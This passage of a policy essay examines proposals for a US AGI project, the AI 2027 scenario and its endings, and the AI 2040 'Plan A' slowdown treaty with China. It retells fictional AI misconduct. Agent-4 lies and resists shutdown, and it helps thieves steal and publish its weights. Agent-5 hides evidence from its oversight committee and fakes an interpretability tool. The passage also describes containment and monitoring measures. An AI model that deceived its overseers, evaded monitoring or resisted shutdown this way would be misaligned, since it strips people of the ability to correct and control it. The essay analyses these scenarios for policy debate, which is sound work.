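Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", a claim for which Lovely found no evidence in the report. Helberg added that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the US military. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that Helberg suggested easing the rules for building data centres, and that OpenAI and other technology companies had been asking for more government investment in AI. Some of these companies would probably be contractors for the programme.

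Kuiken, who proposed the idea to the other commissioners, made a more careful argument. He told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This is an argument for the programme as insurance, and Lovely's criticism does not defeat it, because it doesn't depend on China already racing. But no discovery about China could count against it. It also gives no guide to how large the programme should be, and it depends on the programme not provoking a race itself.

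Two weeks before Kuiken spoke to Axios in February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused a surprise of this kind by releasing a model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning. DeepSeek openly said it was pursuing AGI, so at least one capable Chinese company was in the race. That does not prove there was a Chinese state project, just as American companies' pursuit of AGI at the time did not prove there was a secret US government one.

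The interviewers also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken answered that he would rather the US government had it than China's, and that there were risks "along the way" to confront. But US ownership would not help if the government couldn't control the system. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was not worried by the lack of regulation and said complacency about China would concern him more.

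### What happened to the recommendation

When Axios published the interview, the commissioners were still presenting their report to members of Congress. Congress was busy with the budget, and work on specific legislation had not yet picked up. In December 2025, President Trump signed the annual defence act, which required the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study AI more advanced than today's, including AGI. This fell far short of the programme to build AGI that the commission had called for.

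The commission's priorities had changed by then. Its November 2025 report had 28 recommendations, and The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* puts at the top of the list a new "economic statecraft" agency that would bring together the offices that run export controls and sanctions. The commissioners still wanted a national technology race, but in quantum computing, with a goal they called "Quantum First" by 2030.

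In August 2026, Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网. The commissioners had concluded that American AI companies had nearly run out of open internet text to train on, while China was systematically collecting data from its factories, businesses and streets.

USCC's latest annual report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November 2026 and has one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the main AI proposals among the report's 30 recommendations. Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before Americans could use them in critical infrastructure, national security work or anything involving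 sensitive personal data. A "US Data Initiative" would coordinate how the government manages its data. The article mentions no AGI project, but it does not cover all 30 recommendations.

The commission has demoted its call for a Manhattan Project and has probably dropped it. Schriver and Kuiken, who supported the call, are now the commission's chair and vice chair, so the change is not due to supporters leaving. They may have seen less need for such a project once private companies were spending on the scale of the original Manhattan Project without any push from Congress.

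One concern behind the DX rating remains in the 2026 report, which includes a proposal to require companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale will not use up manufacturing capacity, high-bandwidth memory or chip packaging that the United States needs. Like the DX rating, this requirement is meant to get scarce parts to American AI developers first, but it works by holding back Chinese orders and does not need a government project to receive the chips.

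## What AI 2027 says governments would do and should do

AI 2027 describes month by month how a race to AGI might unfold, which the China commission did not do when it asked Congress to fund one. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it in April 2025. Its first author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's draft to make it more engaging. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

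Eli Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team wrote the scenario because they did not think there were good ones that tried to play events all the way through. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They first reached an ending in which humans go extinct, then wrote a more hopeful one that branches off from the same point.

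AI 2027 presents its scenario as a forecast, not "a recommendation or exhortation". It favors slowing down over racing, but doesn't endorse many of the choices that people make in either ending. Readers can easily forget this because the hopeful ending includes a merged American AGI project and seems to promote it.

### How the government gets drawn in

The leading company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, which names its AI systems Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Pentagon, whose officials care most about how well the system can hack. A staffer gives the president a memo with options that run from business as usual to full nationalisation. Advisers from the technology industry warn that nationalisation would ruin a successful company, so the president only adds security requirements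 to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract.

The new requirements come too late to stop Chinese spies, who use an insider's login to copy the model from about 25 servers, taking roughly 4% of it from each, in under two hours. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. It also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

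In May the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their jobs or their access. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety do too, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. Aschenbrenner wanted extreme vetting to keep out spies, but the vetting in this scenario misses one and removes some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous model.

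By August AI does most of OpenBrain's research, and the White House prepares in case America loses its lead. One plan is to use the Defense Production Act to take other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Another is to attack Chinese data centres. Diplomats consider an arms-control treaty, but the administration prefers to widen America's lead.

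In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it, and they want to shelve it. OpenBrain hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments, which have seen only obsolete models, demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which government officials sit beside the company's leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

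The government now has joint control without a new law or a change of ownership, which is soft nationalisation. The route is believable because each step is small and responds to a new alarm. But the officials on the committee get a vote before they have any independent way to tell whether Agent-4 is safe.

### The vote and the two endings

The worried researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 creates a serious chance of AI taking over. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

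After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop it and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's are harmless. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the president refuses because America is winning. In 2030 an AI that has inherited Agent-5's goals wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones.

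In this ending, the committee keeps its formal authority throughout. It fails because its members depend on the company and the AI for their information, and because nothing bad happens for months after they decide that things are probably fine.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside experts on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, which gives it five times as much expertise as before. The experts question isolated copies of Agent-4 separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the switch.

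To regain the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. In return, the companies' leaders get a place in the merged project. The project's researchers work out how to align the next models, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028 under human control. A treaty with China and an age of abundance follow.

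The merger is legally doubtful because the Defense Production Act no longer lets a president requisition property. AI 2027 avoids this problem by having the other companies cooperate. Their leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for their compute. In practice, getting that cooperation might be the hardest part of the plan.

### What the merger buys and what it costs

The outside experts expose Agent-4 before the merger, so the merger plays no part in that. It mainly adds compute, taking OpenBrain from twice as much as DeepCent to five times as much. Yet by February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent's by a factor of 150, so the American project is only a third faster.

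That is enough to recover the lead that OpenBrain lost by rebuilding its AI. But the president decides to defeat China rather than make a deal, and when some people ask for more time to check the design for superintelligence, OpenBrain presses on because DeepCent is close behind. Aschenbrenner hoped that a merged project would be able to pause for safety, but the one in AI 2027 goes back to racing even though it has gained the compute to pause.

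The drawback is that just five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, control superintelligence. Some of them fantasise about seizing power. They hold back partly because they fear their allies or the AI might betray them, and partly because a secret loyalty would be hard to hide in an AI that reasons in English. The committee adopts some safeguards. All members must approve any change to the AI's instructions, and each can read the others' conversations with it.

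During the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties equal access to the AI, partly because some members might go public if it didn't. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the group in charge would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, but still calls its rule "technofeudalism".

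AI 2027 is a story whose writers chose the numbers and the characters, so it cannot show what a real merger would do. But they were trying to describe how people might keep control of AI, and the best route they found from that starting point still left superintelligence under a committee whose members nobody had elected to that role.

### A closer race between American companies

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals. In reality, several companies were competing for the lead by early 2026, so researchers working with the AI Futures Project wrote a variant in which two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain. In the variant, Agent-4 also fights back when it expects OpenBrain to shut it down, whereas it puts up little resistance in the original.

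Competition makes things worse at first. NeuroMorph rushes out a model that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Public outcry leads Congress to require AI companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for testing. Later, when the warning about Agent-4 leaks, the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's best model to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president shuts Agent-4 down and uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy.

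The government can do this only because a second company has a model nearly as good. In the original story, shutting down Agent-4 means falling back on an older system. A merger before anyone knew which company had the safest AI would remove this advantage.

The variant still doesn't end well. Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal it, and it publishes its weights so that other governments can run it. After a drone attack and threats of nuclear war, the American AI makes a deal that gives three-quarters of the resources of space to Agent-4 and its Chinese ally. Even this outcome depends on the further, generous assumptions that alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in the original.

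### What the authors recommended in 2025

The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* describes a world that could handle an intelligence explosion. Companies there disclose what their unreleased models can do and estimate how much AI is speeding up their research, and government agencies and nonprofits regularly interview the companies' top researchers. The purpose is to prevent what happens in the story, where the public first hears of Agent-4 from a newspaper. METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic came close to these practices, apart from the redactions. The AI Futures Project stated its objection to secrecy more bluntly in the title of another 2025 post, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

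Companies would also publish safety cases, detailed arguments that their AI will not cause a catastrophe. A company could argue that its AI is not working against people, or that the AI could not set the world on a catastrophic path even if it were. A company that could not make a strong case would not develop or release a better model. AI 2027 calls for more research on controlling AI systems' goals, testing and demonstrating what the systems can do, and protecting model weights from theft.

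To prevent a coup, every request that a company's chief executive or the US president made to the AI would be logged and monitored. Companies would publish the AI's instructions, and experts would search them for loopholes. The committee in the slowdown ending keeps logs too, but only its members, their staff and their AI assistants can read them. The United States and China would also coordinate to reduce the pressure to race, and would use inspectors and devices on chips to check that neither was cheating. The same post suggests reading Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, but says it underemphasises international coordination and the difficulty of alignment.

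Marsh gave more specific advice in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog that most of its staff tentatively agreed with. Marsh sorts strategies into four plans. Under Plan A, which the group developed into a full proposal in 2026, the United States and China agree to slow down. Under Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year without a strong agreement, uses that time for alignment research and sabotages projects that won't cooperate. Plans C and D leave the race to companies, and the leading company is somewhat worried about alignment in Plan C and unworried in Plan D. A national AGI project meant to beat China would fall under Plan B. Marsh prefers Plan B to leaving the companies alone but considers an agreement much safer.

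Marsh mainly objects that nobody knows how to end Plan B. America could use its lead to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI that might be misaligned. It could make a deal later, but by then both countries would have spent years producing chips without checks, and neither could be sure what the other had hidden. China might also start a war before America could do any of this. Marsh therefore recommends early steps that would help under any of the four plans and make an agreement more likely.

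| Recommendation | Reason | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| A joint committee of Congress on AGI, perhaps for two years | Few members understand the subject, and the existing committees are overburdened | Hearings, subpoenas and specialist staff to find out what companies are doing |
| More AI experts in the executive branch, especially the White House and the Commerce Department | Officials lack the knowledge to plan for rapid progress | A reserve corps, an advisory board and staff on loan from universities and nonprofits |
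| A registry of AI chips, with their locations and owners | A country won't trust an agreement if it suspects the other has hidden compute | Intelligence work abroad and information-gathering under the Defense Production Act at home |
| A way to convert data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones | Otherwise inspectors might have to unplug the chips, and companies would lobby hard against losing their revenue | Research on the equipment, trials at small data centres, and a few thousand installers and auditors |
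| Early planning for a narrow deal with China | Checking compliance gets harder as China makes more of its own chips | Talks on sharing information about AI progress and inspecting large data centres |

Marsh is much less sure about a "Manhattan Project for AI". It might reduce racing between American companies, but it could also concentrate power, and private companies are usually more competent than governments. Marsh doubts that a US-only project would solve alignment, especially if its leaders did not prioritize it.

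Marsh's list of uncertain policies also includes highly secure data centres. They would make models much harder to steal, which is why Aschenbrenner wants them, but they could also hide an intelligence explosion from outsiders. A country that no longer expects its models to be stolen also has more reason to push ahead.

Marsh has similar doubts about a law that would let the government pool companies' compute. A stronger American position might persuade China to negotiate if China is the one resisting an agreement. But if the United States is the reluctant one, the law would make a deal less likely by making the race look easier to win.

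### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project calls its method scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes a policy has to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and keep asking what each government and company would do next. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* tries the method on a law that would make AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause.

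Suppose Congress passes the law in 2026 and events then follow AI 2027. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally without knowing whether it is aligned. The company may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but DeepCent will catch up if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to influence that choice, partly because there may be no courts left to hear the case if AI takes over. The law might have prevented some risky product releases earlier, and it could do more in a different scenario, such as one about criminals misusing AI, but it would not solve the main problem AI 2027 raises.

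They also found a mistake in their own plan this way. In a draft of their next scenario, they had the United States and China agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet and added a crash programme to develop it.

The China commission's recommendation would have trouble passing this test. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do after getting AGI a year before China. It could hack Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence or simply enjoy the economic growth. The commission did not choose any of these options or propose another.

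A plausible story is still a weak test of a policy. The merger in the slowdown ending passes it, but the authors don't recommend the merger. They also warn that imagining a story in detail can make people too confident in it, so they advise writing several with different starting points.

### Was the forecast too fast, or the ending too lucky?

The slowdown ending depends on six things going right. The researchers have to catch Agent-4, although AI 2027 calls it very plausible that they would fail. Agent-4 has to accept its shutdown, rival companies have to give up their compute, the new alignment methods have to work within months, China has to refrain from war and the committee has to share power. If each had an independent 70% chance, all six would happen about 12% of the time. The 70% is only an illustration, but anyone who wants to copy the merger needs a reason to expect better odds.

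Critics complain that the story moves too fast. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but his median forecast was 2028, and other team members had medians as late as 2032. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.

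Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The best score on a well-known coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the 85% they had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of their prediction. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace.

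Their dates began to move closer again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. He helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge, but this was one of its more specific predictions.

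Lifland and colleagues made their biggest revision in November, when METR's report on Anthropic led them to move their forecast for fully automated AI research back to 2027. In August, even their fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimates implied. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

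The authors deserve credit for publishing their errors and revising their views in both directions. But most of the latest shift rests on one report about one company, and METR's figure for AI's share of the speed-up is a guess. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out, METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version omits the evidence for this. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) describes several other people who shortened their forecasts after the report and many who remain sceptical.

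These checks mostly concern the technology. The forecast about the government is still almost untested, because its first major event, the theft of Agent-2, is set in February 2027.

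## The AI 2027 authors' alternative: a slowdown agreed with China

The AI 2027 authors recommended neither of that scenario's endings. In July 2026 they published the course they do recommend, which they call Plan A, in another long scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

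Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI if the current race continues. According to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he expects progress to be too fast, and the systems' work too complex, for anyone to follow.

The story assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other government acts in its own interest and cheats when it would benefit. Plan A is therefore a test of whether a deal could last even with a self-interested China, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an American president would propose one.

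Under Plan A, governments would decide what companies may train, but the companies would keep the finished models. Governments would therefore have only one of the two powers that define a government-led project. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others would continue to build and sell AI. The leading laboratories would stay separate and publish nearly all their research, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to merge them and hide their work from China.

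### How the deal would work

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election. The United States and China halt large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029 and have their inspection system ready in 2030.

New chips would be relatively easy to control. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. All are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. The US and Chinese governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to check.

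Next, the inspectors would count the chips already in use. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. The authors estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips.

The two countries would then move those chips into licensed data centres, where each could monitor the other's companies. Engineers would need another one to two years to get the monitoring equipment ready. Some American data centres would go to places such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them if America broke the deal. When a reader objected that Mongolia has too little electricity, an AI Futures Project author replied that AI will need new power stations anyway, so the companies might as well build them there.

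The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, separates data centres for research and training from those that run finished models for customers. Technology companies would still own and operate the research centres, but these would be grouped on campuses where American and Chinese auditors check the logs. Anyone could buy compute there and study the newest models with the same access as a company's own researchers, but the model weights would stay inside.

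With inspections in place, the two governments would cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together in the early 2030s. They would try to get most of the improvement from more compute rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but can't stop researchers from remembering an idea. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI roughly as able as the best human experts, and stay at that level until about 2040.

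AI at that level might still be misaligned, so the authors rely mainly on containing it. Guards would search people leaving the data centres, and AIs from rival companies and countries would watch one another. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would slow any attempt to copy the weights over the network. That limit allows about 32 terabytes a year, so Alexander's claim that the copying would take decades is right only if the weights fill several hundred terabytes or the thief gets just a small part of the bandwidth.

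Huge numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment. Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that they had succeeded, governments would give AI the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would follow. Human leaders would still make everyday policy, but the AI could refuse an order to launch. Aschenbrenner's plan contains no transfer of power this large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, would prefer a slower handover and believes the authors would too.

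The authors don't want to wait much longer because they expect the deal to break down eventually. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Hidden projects would also become more dangerous as chips and algorithms improved.

### What the Consortium would decide

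In Plan A, the Consortium is the international regulator, not a group of companies working for one government. It would set the capability ceiling and decide which training methods to ban. The authors want research to be public so that outsiders can check those decisions. Today, an official who wants to regulate an AI company has to rely on that company's employees, because few other experts have seen the evidence. Publishing research would also weaken companies' incentive to race. For example, a company would gain little by developing AI that reasons in a form people can't read if its competitors got the method immediately.

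The drawback is that people running a secret project could read the research too. The supplement compares four options and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Option | What leaves the research data centres | New training? | Progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except model weights and much of the training data | Yes | 67% |
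| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, weights bound for customer data centres, and the researchers themselves | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only weights bound for customer data centres | Yes | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale research stops | No | None |

The authors choose the option that leaks most because they worry more about bad regulation than about hidden projects.

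They are much vaguer about how the Consortium would settle a dispute. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. Its author doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disagreements.

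One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought openness and case-by-case bargaining would still be a big improvement on today. That may be right, but the plan depends on the ceiling being in the right place, and nobody knows who would win a dispute over where to set it. Aschenbrenner's proposal has a similar gap, since it lacks a chain of command.

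Even a good decision might be hard to enforce. A reader in the AI 2040 discussion imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new technique that makes its models subtly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time they find signs that the technique makes AI more likely to scheme, everyone has copied it. The reader doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and trusts governments far more to control physical things like chips and factories.

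### The chips nobody finds

The scenario assumes that at the start of 2029 the world has as much computing power as 200 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If inspectors found 98.5% of the chips and China had hidden the rest, the hidden 1.5% would equal 3 million H100s, far more than enough to train today's models.

The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to be smaller than this. A reader of its follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, quotes its 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert without giving America clear evidence of cheating. Based on the 2029 total, that is between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100s, with a median of 1.5 million. In the branch of the story that follows a secret Chinese project, the project has only about 500,000.

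When the deal begins, the leading companies are only about a year from superintelligence, so one reader asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to get there. An author answered that compute is one of the main drivers of AI research, and the secret project would have far less of it. Half of the world's 200 million H100s were going into AI research, so the project's 500,000 would be 1/200 of the amount used for research. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, an author said the leading companies alone would have about thirty times as much compute as the project.

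If research speed were proportional to compute, a thirtyfold cut would turn one year of work into thirty. The slowdown should be smaller than that, because clever researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If a thirtyfold cut slows research tenfold, a year of work would take ten years, which is the delay the authors describe. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a project with three times as many chips would need less than five years for that work, and one with six times as many would need about three. This estimate is far cruder than the authors' model, but it shows how much the delay depends on the number of hidden chips. Raising that number from 500,000 H100s to the authors' own median would triple it.

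Another assumption is that the secret project cannot use the legal AIs, which by then would be as good as top human experts, to do its research. The authors expect monitoring of the customer data centres to prevent this. The Consortium also has to keep algorithmic progress slow, because about two-thirds of it would leak. If public research made training ten times more efficient and two-thirds of that gain leaked, measured on a logarithmic scale, each hidden chip would do the work of nearly five. Two factors could limit the secret project: a bigger project would be easier to discover, and one reader thinks chips mostly fail after about five years of use.

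The authors estimate about a 10% chance that a secret project matches top human experts by 2040 without being discovered, and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or weakens badly by then. Davidson's objection to Plan A, which is about what happens if the deal collapses, is therefore more worrying than a secret project. Under the plan, both countries keep building data centres while the rules hold back research. If the rules collapsed, companies could immediately use all that compute, which Davidson calls "dry tinder", for an intelligence explosion. The authors are interested in a version that limits compute instead, which would also be easier to enforce.

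### A better algorithm

Chip control works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. One reader of AI 2040 thinks that researchers will probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware and that under Plan A they would publish it. The reader wants security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, like those that governments use for nuclear weapons.

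Barnett (2025) offers some evidence for this worry. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, that developers used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the compute used to develop each one and concluded that limits on compute alone, even ones as strict as eight H100 chips, were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A secret project with 500,000 chips would face no such limit. But Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations had doubled every year. Training a leading model with a new method also takes more compute than inventing the method.

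An author answered that banning researchers from discussing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though they were open to a ban if there were political will for it. Another commenter asked what secrecy would achieve if both governments had inspectors in every laboratory. Each government would learn of the efficient algorithm and could run it without the other knowing. I think this is a good reply to the secrecy proposal, but it doesn't solve Plan A's problem, since publishing the algorithm would give it to everyone else.

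One commenter made a more drastic proposal, that both sides destroy the factories that make advanced chips and the specialised machines inside them. The commenter estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to negotiate another deal if the first collapsed. An author considered this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly that 100,000 hidden chips, which give little advantage while data centres are plentiful, might be decisive once those were gone.

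### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement argues that the plan assumes too much about American politics, because it works only if politicians believe by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. The reader thinks most presidential candidates would find the first idea absurd.

The same reader asks why a government that had come to fear AI companies wouldn't just take them over. A takeover is easier to explain to voters than a verified treaty, and the candidate with the simplest answer might win. The reader also doubts that a deal with China is compatible with private ownership, because a government that believed in superintelligence would never leave it in private hands. That claim is too strong, since American utilities own nuclear reactors under strict federal control and a government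 could treat AI companies the same way. The reader also relies on the Defense Production Act, which no longer allows a takeover. But the point about voters is a good one, and the story doesn't have to address it because of the rule that America makes only good decisions.

One of the authors concedes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that the plan "probably won't happen". The author expects political support to grow as AI disrupts more of society, but secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding. The scenario starts the deal about a year before that. If the group's latest forecast of fully automated AI research in 2027 is right, a deal in 2029 would come too late for the reassuring estimates about hidden chips to apply.

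China might refuse as well. In the scenario, China signs because it is losing and would prefer an enforced tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. China's leaders may not believe they need one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid defeat. The plan's author replied that if China did catch up, America would have more reason to want a deal.

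Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspectors can establish whether both sides are keeping a deal but can't make the deal attractive to them. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Mowshowitz accepts that finding terms would be difficult, but answers that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them.

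### What the plan would cost

Under Plan A, most of the economy would run on AI in data centres that governments can inspect. Kokotajlo says customers' data centres would stay private, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this guarantee is weak. According to that critique, the plan caps the computing power for services that keep no record of users' requests at 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that protection. Services that keep some requests could use another 100 million. The plan would also ban further advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid monitoring by running a good model at home.

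An author replied that Plan A would still work without the ban and with much more private use. The author also argued that surveillance would be worse in a race, where fewer companies and countries would have leading models and the public would know less about them. A commenter answered that governments able to carry out Plan A could always carry out a version without the privacy protections. This criticism holds even if surveillance would be worse in a race, because the plan has elaborate penalties for cheating on the chip rules but none for cheating on privacy.

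Naam calls Plan A authoritarian and the danger it addresses made up. Mowshowitz replies that democracies already accept comparable intrusions, such as income-tax reporting and the Covid restrictions, without becoming dictatorships, but agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Most of the argument about liberty therefore depends on the forecast, since few people would accept these controls to prevent something they don't expect.

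Other critics worry that a slowdown would delay cures and economic growth. Alexander answers that the slow path would still be faster than anything most optimists imagine. In the scenario, AI produces enough wealth to pay every American a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Mowshowitz thinks the authors are optimistic about growth. The case for a slowdown doesn't depend on these figures, but they matter politically because voters are supposed to tolerate the controls in return for the money.

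### What could be done before a treaty

The authors also propose smaller policies for the near future. One would limit the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they release, which would make it harder for an intelligence explosion to begin unnoticed. The group is also recruiting people to develop the monitoring equipment that governments would need to verify a deal.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI company employees wrote to the US government asking for the ability to slow automated AI development. People can support having that ability without agreeing on when to use it. The letter is evidence that concern about automated research extends well beyond a few forecasters, to people whose employers profit from fast development, but it isn't an endorsement of Plan A's ceiling, its Consortium or its date.

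IFP takes a more cautious approach to the same problem. It proposes 23 preparatory measures that are meant to be worthwhile even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. They are also meant to do little to slow the spread of existing AI, avoid penalising careful companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. For example, IFP wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

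Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents greater openness as a return to earlier practice. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how compute and data affect a model's abilities. Companies could publish this kind of information again without a treaty, and it would give governments some of the evidence they need to decide whether to seek one. Plan A would have trouble meeting IFP's standards, because the Consortium would be the sort of powerful regulator that IFP wants to avoid creating too early.

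## The case for keeping several private developers

Plan A would keep the AI companies separate, but it depends on a treaty that China might refuse to sign. Two other arguments for private development don't need a treaty. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024, updated March 2025), a research note published by the nonprofit Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue against merging the American companies. Nick Bostrom argues against letting the government own them. One can accept either argument without the other, and Bostrom's model would allow a single company, provided that people all over the world could buy its shares.

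Hadshar and Davidson define centralisation as only one Western project doing pretraining. Their definition doesn't include a rule that every company must get permission before a large training run, and they would consider such a rule. They compare one project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security.

### Racing at home and with China

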